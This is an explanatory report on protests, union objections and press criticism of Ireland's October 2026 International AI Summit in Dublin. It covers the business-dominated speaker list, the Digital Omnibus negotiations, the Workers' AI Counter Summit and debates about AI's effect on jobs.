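# Protests and press criticism of Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin, October 2026

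## What the Dublin summit was and why Ireland held it

The International AI Summit was a one-day conference on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Irish government held in Dublin on 14 October 2026. It took place midway through Ireland's six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws. Ministers called the summit a flagship event of the presidency. Trade unions, left-wing and pro-Palestinian groups, opponents of data centres (buildings whose computers run AI and other online services and use a lot of electricity) and parts of the press objected to it, for quite different reasons.

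Delegates arriving that morning had to walk past striking public sector workers and a group of protesters who had come because of the summit, then go through two rounds of security and identity checks. The strike was national and had also closed the schools. Carolan (2026) described the scene in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* for Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy.

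### The event

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment organised the summit at the Royal Dublin Society (RDS) in Ballsbridge, a few hundred metres from the US embassy. Peter Burke heads the department, and Niamh Smyth is its junior minister for AI.

The department projected about 1,500 attendees in *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* (2026), published on 4 June. Press reports repeated that number, but it is not a count of who came. Delegates could attend only by invitation, according to the department's summit website, *International AI Summit*. Carolan (2026) reported in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* that the guest list was still not public five days before the event.

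The public could watch a live stream on the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's event page, *International AI Summit*, and companies could apply to show their products in an exhibition at the venue. But people watching at home could not question a European commissioner or talk informally with an official, and Carolan was worried about whose interests were represented at the summit.

The summit's theme changed in the spring. In March, the department's *Ireland’s International AI Summit will officially launch European AI Innovation Month* (2026) gave it as "Enabling AI to Power European Growth". By 13 April, in the department's *Harnessing AI* (2026), it had become "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". The department gave no reason when it announced the new wording, and may just have wanted a livelier title. Still, "competitiveness" is a loaded word in Brussels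 because it is the main reason the EU has given for loosening its digital rules.

Organisers divided the programme into three strands:

- "Applied AI & Sectoral Value Creation" covered uses of AI in particular industries, among them healthcare, finance, manufacturing, farming and public services.
- "Infrastructure – Building Europe's AI Capacity" covered computing power, chips, quantum technology, connectivity and energy.
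- "The AI Opportunity Ahead" covered newer developments, such as AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, along with "workforce transformation".

So the plan did cover AI's effect on jobs, but as part of an opportunity. The website treated regulation similarly, promising discussion of "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage". There was no natural place for a critic who thought that AI might be bad for workers, or that some rules are worth having even when they cost businesses money. By Carolan's count, 37 of the 45 speaking slots went to companies or business groups.

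The summit also opened European AI Innovation Month, a series of events that the Irish presidency ran jointly with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The series began in Dublin on 14 October and closed in Brussels on 17 November with the European Apply AI Summit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a keynote in Dublin. Both the series and the Dublin summit were about developing AI and getting it into use. Ireland did not set up the summit as a forum for deciding whether or how fast to adopt the technology.

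### The Council presidency and the Digital Omnibus

The presidency of the Council rotates among member states every six months. Ireland holds it from 1 July to 31 December 2026, its eighth term and its first since 2013. For most EU laws, the Commission makes a proposal, the Council and the European Parliament each settle a position on it, and the two then negotiate a common text. The presidency cannot make law on its own, but it runs the Council's meetings and drafts compromises that enough governments will accept. This gives it real influence over what the governments agree, which is why critics cared that Ireland was hosting technology executives during its term.

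The law they meant was the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data; the rules on website cookies; the Data Act; and the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. The Commission describes the package as simplification, and its backers promised savings of €5 billion by 2029, but critics call it deregulation.

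The Omnibus package contained two separate regulations, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) made clear in March, and they have moved at very different speeds.

The AI part was finished before the summit. Negotiators failed to reach a deal on 29 April but reached a provisional one on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, along with a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced. On 29 June, EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

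It mainly delays the AI Act's duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among those affected, and warns companies not to interpret the change as a general pause in regulation. Workers whose employers use such systems will still get the protections sixteen months later than planned.

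The other part, which would change the GDPR and the cookie rules, was much less advanced. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported on 6 October that the governments were close to a deal among themselves but the camps in Parliament were still far apart. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, a week after the summit (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with Parliament had to wait until its members agreed one of their own.

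The Council's text is a mixed result for industry. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information somebody could use to identify an individual would not always count as personal. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments refused and kept the existing definition. They also rejected a single EU-wide portal for reporting cyber incidents, preferring national ones. But under their text, websites would no longer need consent for cookies that provide a service, measure audiences or keep a device secure, so users would see fewer banners.

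The dispute is sharpest over AI training. The Council's text clarifies the legal ground on which companies may use personal data to train AI. It would also let them process sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with safeguards that the Council says it has added, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) called the decision "digital expropriation" and said it created massive loopholes for AI. The group had already criticized a leaked draft from the Irish presidency, in *KI* (2026), for putting AI companies' profits ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights. That is a campaigner's reading, but the draft does show that Ireland was proposing wording as well as chairing meetings.

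The GDPR changes were still a proposal on 17 November, when Muna Turki reported on a European Trade Union Institute study in an item listed on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*. According to the study, the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used the GDPR's right to request their own data in disputes over their rights at work. The data part of the Omnibus therefore matters to unions as well as to privacy campaigners.

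When Ireland held the summit, the AI part of the Omnibus was already law, and the Council and Parliament had agreed on it before Ireland took the chair. On the data part, Ireland was still finishing the talks among governments, and the talks with Parliament were yet to come. Carolan therefore oversimplified slightly when she wrote before the summit that Ireland was chairing the "final stages" of the Omnibus negotiations. Her underlying point is sounder, because Ireland put executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on a stage one week before it closed a Council text on how companies may use people's data to train AI. The summit probably did not decide that text, since Ströbele Romero had said eight days before the event that the governments looked set to allow the AI training that campaigners opposed.

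### The government's case

Investment was the most consistent theme in ministers' case for the summit from March to October. Burke said in March that the summit would "attract further investment and strengthen Europe's digital resilience and competitiveness". Smyth described Ireland as "the bridge between Europe and the global tech sector" and wanted it to become "the premier destination for the next generation of technology". A month later, Smyth used the phrase "the go-to hub".

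The government also argued that Ireland was the obvious host. According to its *International AI Summit 2026*, sixteen of the world's top twenty technology companies have their main EU establishment in Ireland, as do eight of the leading providers of the large AI models that other products run on. This is a fair reason to hold an AI conference in Dublin, but it also raises the question of how independent of those companies an Irish government can be. Carolan noted that Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025, and that the official budget watchdog, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, had just warned about the country's dependence on such receipts. When ministers explained the summit, they talked about investment and skills but did not mention tax.

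The second argument was about Europe. The Taoiseach (Irish prime minister), Micheál Martin, said in June that AI gave Europe "a generational opportunity" and that it could lead in responsible AI "by combining innovation with democratic values and public trust". Burke said that the summit would show how AI could "supercharge both domestic and EU competitiveness". In July, the department's *Minister Burke sets out Enterprise, Tourism and Employment Priorities* presented the summit alongside a legislative programme with a strong emphasis on cutting the regulatory burden on business. The department's list of priority laws did not name the Digital Omnibus, but it included a promise to "drive forward simplification measures". When the Council agreed its position on the data rules in October, Thomas Byrne, the minister of state for European affairs, defended it in the same terms ministers had used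 for the summit, saying it would cut compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation".

Trust, safety and skills also came up, usually as conditions for getting AI adopted. Smyth said in March that success depended on "merging rapid progress with trust and accountability", and that the government was working "in lockstep with the European Commission and our industry partners", and named the same two partners again in April. Smyth did not mention unions or civil society groups in either statement. The unions complained publicly some months later.

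By the eve of the summit, Smyth was speaking more directly to people's worries. In *International AI Summit in Dublin* (2026), an interview in the regional newspaper the Anglo Celt, the minister accepted that some people were "cautious" about AI because they feared losing their jobs, and hoped it would create new ones. Smyth pointed to €150 million in the budget for training in AI and digital skills, and called human oversight "incredibly important". The minister also said small Irish firms would gain, because they could meet the big AI developers at the RDS and learn what state funding was available. The unions had asked for a say, and the closest ministers came to answering them before the event was this account of how workers could adapt to AI.

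### Timeline of the protests and criticisms

- July 2026: Irish trade unions publicly criticised the lack of worker representation at the summit. Organisers later added one speaker from the Communications Workers' Union (CWU), after members of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, challenged the minister at a committee hearing.
- 29 September: Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats member of parliament, obtained a figure for the summit's cost to the presidency budget, €341,000, through a parliamentary question.
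- 8 October: Casey (2026), in *Protest to take place at International AI Summit in Dublin next week*, named some of the groups planning to demonstrate: the left-wing party People Before Profit and the campaigns Your Tech = Their Deaths and Pals for Palestine Ireland.
- 9 October: Carolan published the count of speaking slots. On the same day Hosford (2026), in *Dublin AI summit ‘will not be affected by industrial action’*, reported for the Irish Examiner on the coming strike.
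- 10 and 11 October: The Digital and Techworker Alliance (DATA), the CWU's branch for technology workers, held its own Workers' AI Counter Summit in Dublin.
- 14 October: The summit took place, with protesters and striking workers outside. Inside, the government launched the "Dublin Declaration" on trusted AI.
- 19 October: The US broadcaster NPR took the workers' side of the story to an American audience, with a report by Rubin (2026), in *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI*.
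- November: Opponents of data centres held a march.

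## Who was given speaking slots and who was left out

The most precise criticism of the summit came from Carolan, who, five days before the event, counted the 45 speaking slots on the official agenda by the kind of organisation each speaker came from.

| Speakers from | Slots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 37 | 82% |
| Irish government (the Taoiseach and three ministers) | 4 | 9% |
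| European Commission (three commissioners) | 3 | 7% |
| Trade unions | 1 | 2% |
| Civil society organisations | 0 | 0% |
| Universities | 0 | 0% |

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent slots. Meta, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic and AMD had people on panels, as did firms founded in Europe such as Stripe, SAP and Mistral.

The 82% is arguably too low a measure of the imbalance, because seven of the eight other speakers were ministers or commissioners, whom a government hosting an EU event would put on stage whatever the subject. Without them, business would have had 37 of 38 slots, or 97%.

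Which figure is fairer depends on why you think the officials were there. Ministers and commissioners answer to the public, unlike a chief financial officer, and some of them disagreed with the industry's allies in Washington. Henna Virkkunen had said in September that the Commission would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite US resistance. The White House preferred a voluntary accord with six American AI and chip companies, five of which had speakers in Dublin. Delegates could therefore hear from people who believed in regulation. But 37 of 38 is the better figure for judging whom the Irish government chose to hear from outside government.

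In September, the summit website listed 27 speakers: the three Irish hosts, two commissioners and 22 company executives. The executives made up 81% of the list and were the only speakers on it from outside government. The organisers said they would add more speakers, so the list is only a partial check on Carolan's final total, but the proportions hardly changed as the programme grew.

It would be slightly more accurate to say that business dominated, rather than the "tech industry", as Carolan's headline had it. Most of the executives came from technology firms, but the list also included the chief executives of Ryanair, the food company Kerry Group and the contractor Mercury Engineering. Companies like these mostly buy AI, and may well want stricter rules for their suppliers than the suppliers want for themselves.

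A count of slots also treats them all as equal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the morning's keynote, while the trade unionist shared a ten-minute slot. Counting minutes would probably have made the agenda look even more lopsided. Carolan also seems to have left out session chairs. Mairead McGuinness, a former EU commissioner, led one of the discussions but doesn't fit any of the eight non-business places in the count.

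A count of speakers also can't show whether an executive raised awkward points or a campaigner wasted a slot. Carolan reported on the day that McGuinness had asked a group of European corporate leaders, including people from Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson, what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. That was a reasonable question to ask them, but the agenda had no slot for a consumer group or a privacy lawyer who might have answered differently.

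### The health panel

Carolan's best example was a panel called "AI Transforming Health: From Discovery to Patient Care". The speakers came from three pharmaceutical companies (Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and Sanofi) and from Nuritas, an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides, short chains of amino acids, some with medical uses. Nobody on the panel represented a health authority or patients.

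These companies discover drugs, so they were a reasonable choice for the first half of the title. The second half, patient care, also involves health services, which decide whether to use an AI tool on a ward, and patients, who live with the results. A doctor might have asked who is responsible when the software misses a tumour, and a patient group might have asked who gets to see the scans.

The second of those questions was under debate in October. The Council's text on the Digital Omnibus would let companies use sensitive data, including health records, to develop AI, with safeguards. The panel had four companies with an interest in health data and no one representing the people the data is about.

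### The academics and the rights commission

Carolan found no academics on the panels, although an early description by the Government of Ireland had said that the panels would bring together "policymakers, industry leaders and academic experts". The event page of the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU also mentioned researchers alongside policymakers, innovators and business leaders. Many academics may have been in the audience, and some of the executives may do research.

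The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), a public body with a formal role in protecting fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act, asked early for a place at the summit. On 17 April its director, Deirdre Malone, wrote to Jean Carberry, an assistant secretary at the enterprise department, that it was "critical" to have experts on human rights and equality as speakers, panellists and participants, and offered to suggest names (*Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment*, 2026).

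After two months without a reply, Malone wrote to Carberry again on 15 June, in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (Malone, 2026). Malone welcomed the references to trustworthy AI in the first details of the programme but found no discussion of fundamental rights. The final agenda included Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, who could speak about rights with some authority, but no independent rights expert of the kind Malone had asked for.

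Companies had easier access to the government. On 15 April, two days before Malone's first letter, Carberry and the AI minister, Niamh Smyth, attended a meeting of the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, where the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment consults businesses about digital policy. Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Stripe, Johnson & Johnson and Ibec, Ireland's main employers' group, sent representatives. According to the department's minutes, *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 15 April 2026* (2026), an official briefed them on the summit. Members offered to help, and the government side said the organisers would get in touch if they needed it.

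All six of those companies later had speakers at the summit. The minutes record only an offer of help, so they don't show that the forum chose them, and firms of that size would probably have been on any list. It is more telling that the department was settling the themes and speakers with "key stakeholders", and that the two it named were IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign companies, and Enterprise Ireland, which supports Irish ones. Planning a conference with two agencies whose job is to promote business tends to produce a business conference, even if nobody set out to exclude human rights lawyers.

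### How a trade unionist got on the programme

Unions eventually got a speaker, after complaints over the summer. On 16 July the Financial Services Union (2026), which represents workers in banking and finance, called on the government to invite unions to the summit. Smyth had said that people from government, industry and research would discuss the future of AI in the workplace. John O'Connell, the union's general secretary, objected that this left out the employees "whose jobs are under threat". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported the unions' demand the next day.

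O'Connell's union had already negotiated an agreement with Bank of Ireland on managing AI's effects on staff, and had taken part in EU-level talks in which unions and banks agreed a set of principles. It had also published research on AI at work with TASC, an Irish think tank. O'Connell was not asking the government to keep AI out of workplaces, and his union had practical experience of bringing AI into a large employer, which was meant to be the summit's subject.

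The complaint had no visible effect for some time. On 4 September the CWU's *GSG 26-26 Workers' AI Counter Summit* (2026), a circular advertising the alternative event its tech workers were organising, still said the government's summit "does not include any worker representatives". The circular was not carefully checked, since it gave the wrong date for the summit, but the union would presumably have known if one of its own people was due to speak there.

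By 9 October the agenda included a CWU representative, who shared a ten-minute slot called "The Changing World of Work" with Technology Ireland, an employers' group. If the two speakers split the time evenly, workers' representatives had about five minutes of a full-day conference.

Accounts differ on why the organisers changed their minds. In her 9 October article, Carolan described the public criticism in July and wrote that organisers "subsequently" added the CWU. Five days later, she reported more specifically that they did so after members of the Oireachtas had challenged the minister in charge at a committee hearing a few weeks earlier. Sinéad Gibney, a member of that committee, also asked the government what the summit cost. The Financial Services Union credited its own lobbying, including a meeting with Smyth, in *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation*,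 a statement dated 13 October 2026.

The hearing seems the most likely reason a speaker was added. If the CWU's circular was right, there was still no speaker after seven weeks of union criticism, but one appeared within the next five. The minister had to answer questions in parliament during or just before those five weeks. This inference rests only on timing, and the unions' complaints may well be why politicians raised the matter at all.

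The finance union's lobbying seems to have won it only an invitation to attend as a delegate. O'Connell accepted with some irritation, saying that unions "should not have to lobby Government to receive an invite". O'Connell said the union would argue at the summit that employers should negotiate the use of AI with unions through collective bargaining, rather than introduce it on their own terms.

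### The government's reasons for the line-up

The official reason for inviting so many executives was that the summit was about using AI. According to the April minutes, its focus was "the shift from research excellence to real-world AI deployment". If that was the focus, it makes sense to invite companies that build or use AI, and the absence of professors is less surprising.

Smyth also treated the speakers as an achievement in themselves. When the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) announced the first names in June, she said that their participation "reflects Ireland's growing status as a hub" for AI innovation, investment and policy. The president of Microsoft demonstrates that status better than a patient advocate does, however good the advocate's speech. On the eve of the summit, Smyth told the Anglo Celt that every session reflected what she was hearing every day.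 That is plausible, but what a minister for AI hears depends on who speaks to her.

The summit's focus on deployment is a decent defence of inviting executives, but a much weaker defence of the gaps in the speaker list. The summit's themes included public services, where hospitals and public agencies put AI to work. Workers are also part of deployment, because they have to use the systems or compete with them. A summit about real-world use had more reason than a research conference to invite a nurse or a bank clerk.

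### The conflict-of-interest argument

An unbalanced agenda would matter less if Ireland had only been hosting a trade fair. Carolan's larger worry was that Ireland was also helping to write the rules for companies on the stage. She did not lay the argument out formally, but it has four steps:

1. Ireland was chairing the talks among EU governments on the Digital Omnibus.
2. Some of the companies speaking at the summit stood to gain or lose from those changes, for example from the rules on training AI with personal data.
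3. The Irish state relies on a few large American technology companies for a great deal of its tax revenue.
4. Ireland therefore had a financial reason to keep such companies happy, and the summit gave them time with the officials who shape the rules, while hardly anyone on the agenda was there to put the opposing case.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the third is strong because Microsoft and Apple paid 40% of corporation tax. Carolan connected that money to the 2027 budget, announced the week before the summit, which cut income tax, raised welfare payments and subsidised household energy bills. The budget watchdog warned that these giveaways would entrench the country's dependence on "high-risk corporation tax". Some of the tax schemes that draw American companies to Ireland will also expire by 2030, raising fears that the country will lose some of its appeal. So the government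 has to worry about future revenue as well as the revenue it already collects.

The 40% figure measures how exposed Ireland is to decisions made by a couple of American companies, and that exposure does not depend on the summit. It is not the share of tax paid by the summit's speakers, because Apple was neither among the companies Carolan named as taking part nor on the September list of speakers.

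Carolan expected at least three commissioners, four Irish ministers and an undisclosed number of European officials at the RDS. The EU's network of digital ambassadors was due to meet in Dublin the following day. There was no public guest list, so outsiders could not tell which companies had sent people or whom they might meet. Large technology firms do not need a summit to talk to the Irish government, though, and several had met the AI minister in April.

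None of this shows that a company got any of the Digital Omnibus text changed, and Carolan did not say that one had. Ireland needed other governments' agreement to settle the text. Before the summit, those governments already looked likely to allow AI training on personal data, and afterwards they rejected the narrower definition of personal data. Showing that the summit made a difference would require comparing successive Irish drafts with a record of who met whom, and when.

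A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone is shown to have given in to it. A judge who owns shares in a company is expected to stand aside from its case, even if everyone thinks the judge is honest, because the losing side cannot check. Ireland could hardly stand aside from the Council presidency, but it could easily have published the guest list and given a few of the 45 slots to people who disagreed with the companies.

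## The Workers' AI Counter Summit of 10 and 11 October

DATA, the CWU's branch for technology workers, was planning its own summit before the government included a trade unionist in the official event at the RDS. The branch held the Workers' AI Counter Summit the weekend before the official event, at the union's headquarters on Dublin's North Circular Road. Members of the public could register. In late summer, the branch had asked workers, researchers and artists to propose talks, workshops, music and films.

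The tagline was "Workers Against Slopaganda", combining "propaganda" with "slop", slang for low-quality material made with AI. In DATA's *AI Counter Summit* (2026), the event's web page, the organisers wrote that the event was "not a blanket rejection of technology", and the CWU gave its members the same assurance. The organisers objected to companies developing AI "simply for profit, regardless of its impact on workers and communities". But DATA also wanted room for "refusal" of products that go against society's interests, which is a stronger position than asking employers to introduce AI more considerately.

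The union saw itself as part of an international movement. Its statement, published in Irish Tech News' *Workers Against Slopaganda, Workers' AI Counter-Summit*, mentioned striking Samsung workers in Korea who wanted a share of AI profits, American students who booed technology executives at graduation ceremonies, and a "Summer of Ludd" festival in New York. The last example fits a little awkwardly with the assurance about technology because the Luddites smashed machines, but many historians would say their real quarrel was with employers over wages and conditions. The CWU's quarrel is much the same.

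### The announced programme

DATA announced four speakers for a panel called "Organising Against the AI Hype", and gave three of them a further topic of their own.

Paris Marx, a technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, was to discuss a forthcoming book, *Hyperscale*, about the data centres behind big technology companies' growth and the communities around those centres. Marx was interested in the power this infrastructure gives its owners as well as the resources it uses.

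Abeba Birhane, who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, was to talk about data workers, the people who label images, rate chatbots' answers or screen violent posts so that AI systems can learn from the results. Covalen, a contractor, employs such workers in Dublin to moderate content for Meta, and CWU members at the firm had already picketed over job losses that the union blamed on AI.

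Sonia Fereidooni, a doctoral student at Cambridge, was to speak about the union drive at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. United Tech and Allied Workers, the British sister union of the CWU branch, had led the drive earlier in the year. Fereidooni belongs to that union and to No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against technology companies' contracts with Israel. Most of the Counter Summit was about how employers use AI on their staff, but DeepMind's staff make the AI, so a union there could also try to influence what the company builds and whom it sells to.

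The fourth panellist was Layla Wade of the Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against monopolies. A separate civil society panel, "AI boom, power for whom?", included Misa Norigami of SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies. The RDS agenda had nothing comparable to this panel. Carolan also listed Oxfam, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh among the organisations taking part.

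John Bohan, one of the organisers, told Carolan that the event would be "far more representative" of how AI affects workers and communities than the government's summit. He also called the public debate about AI "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests", and the organisers accused the government of pandering to technology giants. The Counter Summit was also rather one-sided. All five of these speakers were critics of the industry, and they were mostly writers, researchers and campaigners rather than people with ordinary jobs that AI had changed. The open call for contributions may have brought in more people with such jobs. A union is entitled to hold a one-sided meeting, though, and this one was not also a showpiece of an EU presidency, as the government's summit was.

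The Centre for Digital Ethics also organised what it called a "complementary public-interest conversation" alongside the summit, about the human values and institutions that technology ought to serve. The word "complementary" suggests that the centre wanted to add to the government's summit, while DATA set out to oppose it. Carolan cited both the centre's event and the Counter Summit as evidence of a wider debate than the one on the official agenda.

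### The complaints about AI at work

Reporters at the Counter Summit heard mostly about the workplace. According to The Irish Times' *Employers use AI to monitor staff* (2026), published the day after the summit ended, speakers said that employers were using AI to watch their staff and that staff were not benefiting from it. Attendees also heard that some sectors, including the legal profession, were moving to "completely eliminate" many entry-level roles. A week later, Rubin reported for NPR that the workers' concerns extended to Irish life in general.

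Some of these complaints have better evidence behind them than others.

Employee-tracking software can count keystrokes, time breaks and score performance, and AI makes it cheap to do this to everybody at once. *Irish tech workers at Meta and Covalen can turn to unions*, an opinion piece in the Irish Examiner, contrasted the US, which has no federal limits on worker surveillance, with Ireland and the rest of the EU, where such surveillance would probably violate the GDPR. It added that workers can find those protections harder to enforce without a union. That seems right, because an employee who complains alone is complaining about the person who decides on promotions. The piece quoted Professor Valerio De Stefano, who said that AI at work is also about power, meaning "who directs, monitors and disciplines workers".

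The Digital Omnibus made this complaint more pressing because it had delayed the AI Act's protections for employees whom software monitors or evaluates. As a result, in October 2026 these workers had to rely on the GDPR while governments were renegotiating parts of it.

In an Irish survey by TASC (2025), about 79% of workers who regularly used AI tools said their job performance had improved, and 63% said AI made their overall experience of work better. Men were more likely than women to report good results. The claim that staff gain nothing from AI is therefore too strong if it means that they don't find it useful. However, the 79% figure probably overstates the benefit, because people who find a tool useless tend to stop using it regularly, and the respondents were judging their own performance.

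Still, workers who do a job better don't necessarily gain from it. If an accounts clerk finishes a report in half the time, the clerk may go home earlier or be paid more, or the manager may assign a second report. The survey's performance figure doesn't show which of these happens, and the Counter Summit's complaint is much more plausible as a claim about pay and workload. The Samsung strikers whom the CWU admired were asking for this kind of share in the gains.

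The evidence on entry-level jobs comes from technology rather than law. The Star's *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector* (2026) reports a government analysis which found that employment of under-30s in information and communications technology (ICT) fell by almost a third between 2023 and 2025. Total employment in the sector was down almost 11% year on year in the first quarter of 2026.

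A hiring freeze could account for most of the fall of a third. Suppose that a firm's under-30s are spread evenly between the ages of 22 and 29. If the firm recruits nobody for two years, a quarter of them turn 30 and leave the group without anyone losing a job. This would also explain the findings of a report covered in July in The Irish Times' *Workers fear unproven AI impact on jobs* (2026), which found that workers' fear for their jobs was surging even though few employers had yet replaced anyone with AI. When employers stop hiring graduates, the graduates are left without jobs even though nobody has been replaced.

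None of this shows how much of the fall AI caused. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and some would have recruited fewer juniors even without AI.

Speakers at a later conference, reported on 1 December in The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026), said the data suggested that young and mature workers had been hit about equally. Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, said that hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that had adopted AI most effectively. If young and mature workers have been hit equally, the Counter Summit's focus on beginners was too narrow, because experienced workers are losing out too.

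Estimates of how many jobs AI will affect should carry less weight in this argument. Munis (2026), in *Entry-level tech and finance workers in Ireland are losing their jobs*, put the share of Irish jobs "relatively exposed" to AI at about 63%. Bloomberg Economics, cited by The Star, estimated that 30% of Irish workers were likely to be meaningfully affected, compared with 27% across advanced economies. Neither figure is a forecast of job losses, and the first is about twice the second largely because "exposed" is a looser test than "meaningfully affected".

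The Covalen dispute illustrates the union's fear that workers were training AI to replace them. One worker there told RTÉ that staff had expected an AI system to help them and "had no clue" that it was learning to take over their roles. Owen O'Reilly, a Covalen employee and union representative, doubted that content moderators would exist for much longer. RTÉ noted, however, that there was no confirmation that AI was replacing these workers, directly or indirectly. Meta was cutting human roles while investing billions in AI, which is consistent with the workers' account but also with a company cutting wages to pay for computers. In either case, the moderators lose their jobs because of Meta's spending on AI.

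### Collective bargaining

The CWU mainly wanted workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI, preferably through collective bargaining. Irish workers may join a union, but a private employer has no general legal duty to negotiate with it. Ian McArdle, the CWU's deputy general secretary, called this an "employer veto" that denies much of the workforce any say over the technology. Seán McDonagh, the general secretary, wanted a "radical overhaul" of the voluntary system.

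This demand doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. Workers will care about who sees their keystrokes and what happens to the time they save even if AI destroys few jobs, and they will want to negotiate notice, retraining and redundancy pay if it destroys many. But bargaining helps people who have a job at a firm with a union, and does much less for graduates whom the firm never hired. A union at Covalen also can't easily negotiate with Meta, the customer that decides how much work there is.

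The Financial Services Union's agreement with Bank of Ireland on AI suggests that a large company can accept some negotiation over AI and carry on. Employers would probably still object, with reason, that negotiating over every new tool would slow adoption and that a slow firm may lose business to faster ones.

Before the organisers added a union speaker, McArdle also said that members thought "token representation would be insufficient" to give them a meaningful say. The CWU later accepted its five minutes at the RDS, though it could still reasonably consider that token representation.

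Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin, the union's head of organising, rejected the claim that AI is "inevitable" because it hides the decisions that people make about the technology. She also told RTÉ that, from what the union could see across technology employers, AI was already "here". The two statements are compatible, because a worker can accept that the software has arrived and still think that managers chose what to use it for and could have chosen differently.

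### Other unions

Two days before the summit, Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the public service union Fórsa, told a conference that his union was not "in outright opposition to" AI but wanted workers to benefit from it. His position seems softer than DATA's, though McArdle had also said that the CWU was not opposed to technological advances.

They differed more in what they asked for. In The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026), Callinan complained that 30 organisations had contributed to the AI strategy of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, and that none of them represented workers. Fórsa's members mostly work for the state, which already negotiates with unions, so Callinan could concentrate on getting unions a say when public bodies write their plans. Many of DATA's members work for companies that refuse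 to negotiate with unions. That probably explains the difference in tone better than any disagreement about the technology does.

The HSE example also strengthens the complaint about the RDS line-up. An AI strategy for the health service can change what nurses and administrators do every day, so being left out of it would affect them more than missing a few speeches at a conference.

The Irish Congress of Trade Unions, the umbrella body for the country's unions, disagreed more sharply with the gloomier speakers. On 19 October, The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026) previewed what Congress's general secretary, Owen Reidy, planned to argue. Congress worried that "catastrophising" about job losses would undermine efforts to improve the quality of jobs. Reidy wanted workers to have a central role as workplaces changed.

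The thinking is presumably that people who expect to be replaced will settle for redundancy terms rather than negotiate workloads or limits on monitoring. Fear may also weaken a union's bargaining position, since workers who think their jobs are about to disappear are less likely to risk a dispute. This is a good argument about tactics, but it doesn't show how many jobs will go. If legal firms are eliminating most of their junior work, saying so isn't catastrophising, and a union that played it down would be failing its future members. The evidence from ICT is worrying enough to justify DATA's concern, but it is also mixed, so some of Congress's caution is justified too.

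Danny McCoy, chief executive of the employers' group Ibec, shared some of the unions' worries. A week after the summit, he warned of a "mania" for adopting AI to cut costs (The Irish Times, *‘Mania’ for adopting AI to cut costs poses long-term risks*, 2026). He asked employers whether they were merely swapping a dependency on their employees for "a dependency on AI", and thought the technology giants could end up with the profits. This is close to Marx's point about concentrated power, although McCoy was speaking for the firms that buy AI. Employers who take his advice may keep more staff, but his warning was not an endorsement of collective bargaining.

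### The Taoiseach's answer and the workplace forum

Taoiseach Micheál Martin responded to the critics at the RDS on 14 October. He said that AI would not bring about "displacement" in the public service, urged them to focus on the positives, and announced a new forum on AI's effects in the workplace (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). He also said that Ireland should embrace AI's possibilities without "compromising on our core values".

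The state employs public servants and can decide to keep them, so the promise about displacement would matter to Callinan's members and to the public sector workers who were on strike over pay outside that morning. It offers nothing to a content moderator at Covalen or a trainee solicitor, and the Counter Summit was largely about private employers.

Martin's word is also open to interpretation. A public body could keep every current employee and still shrink by not replacing people who retire, or it could move staff into work they never applied for. Unions would want to know whether either counts as displacement.

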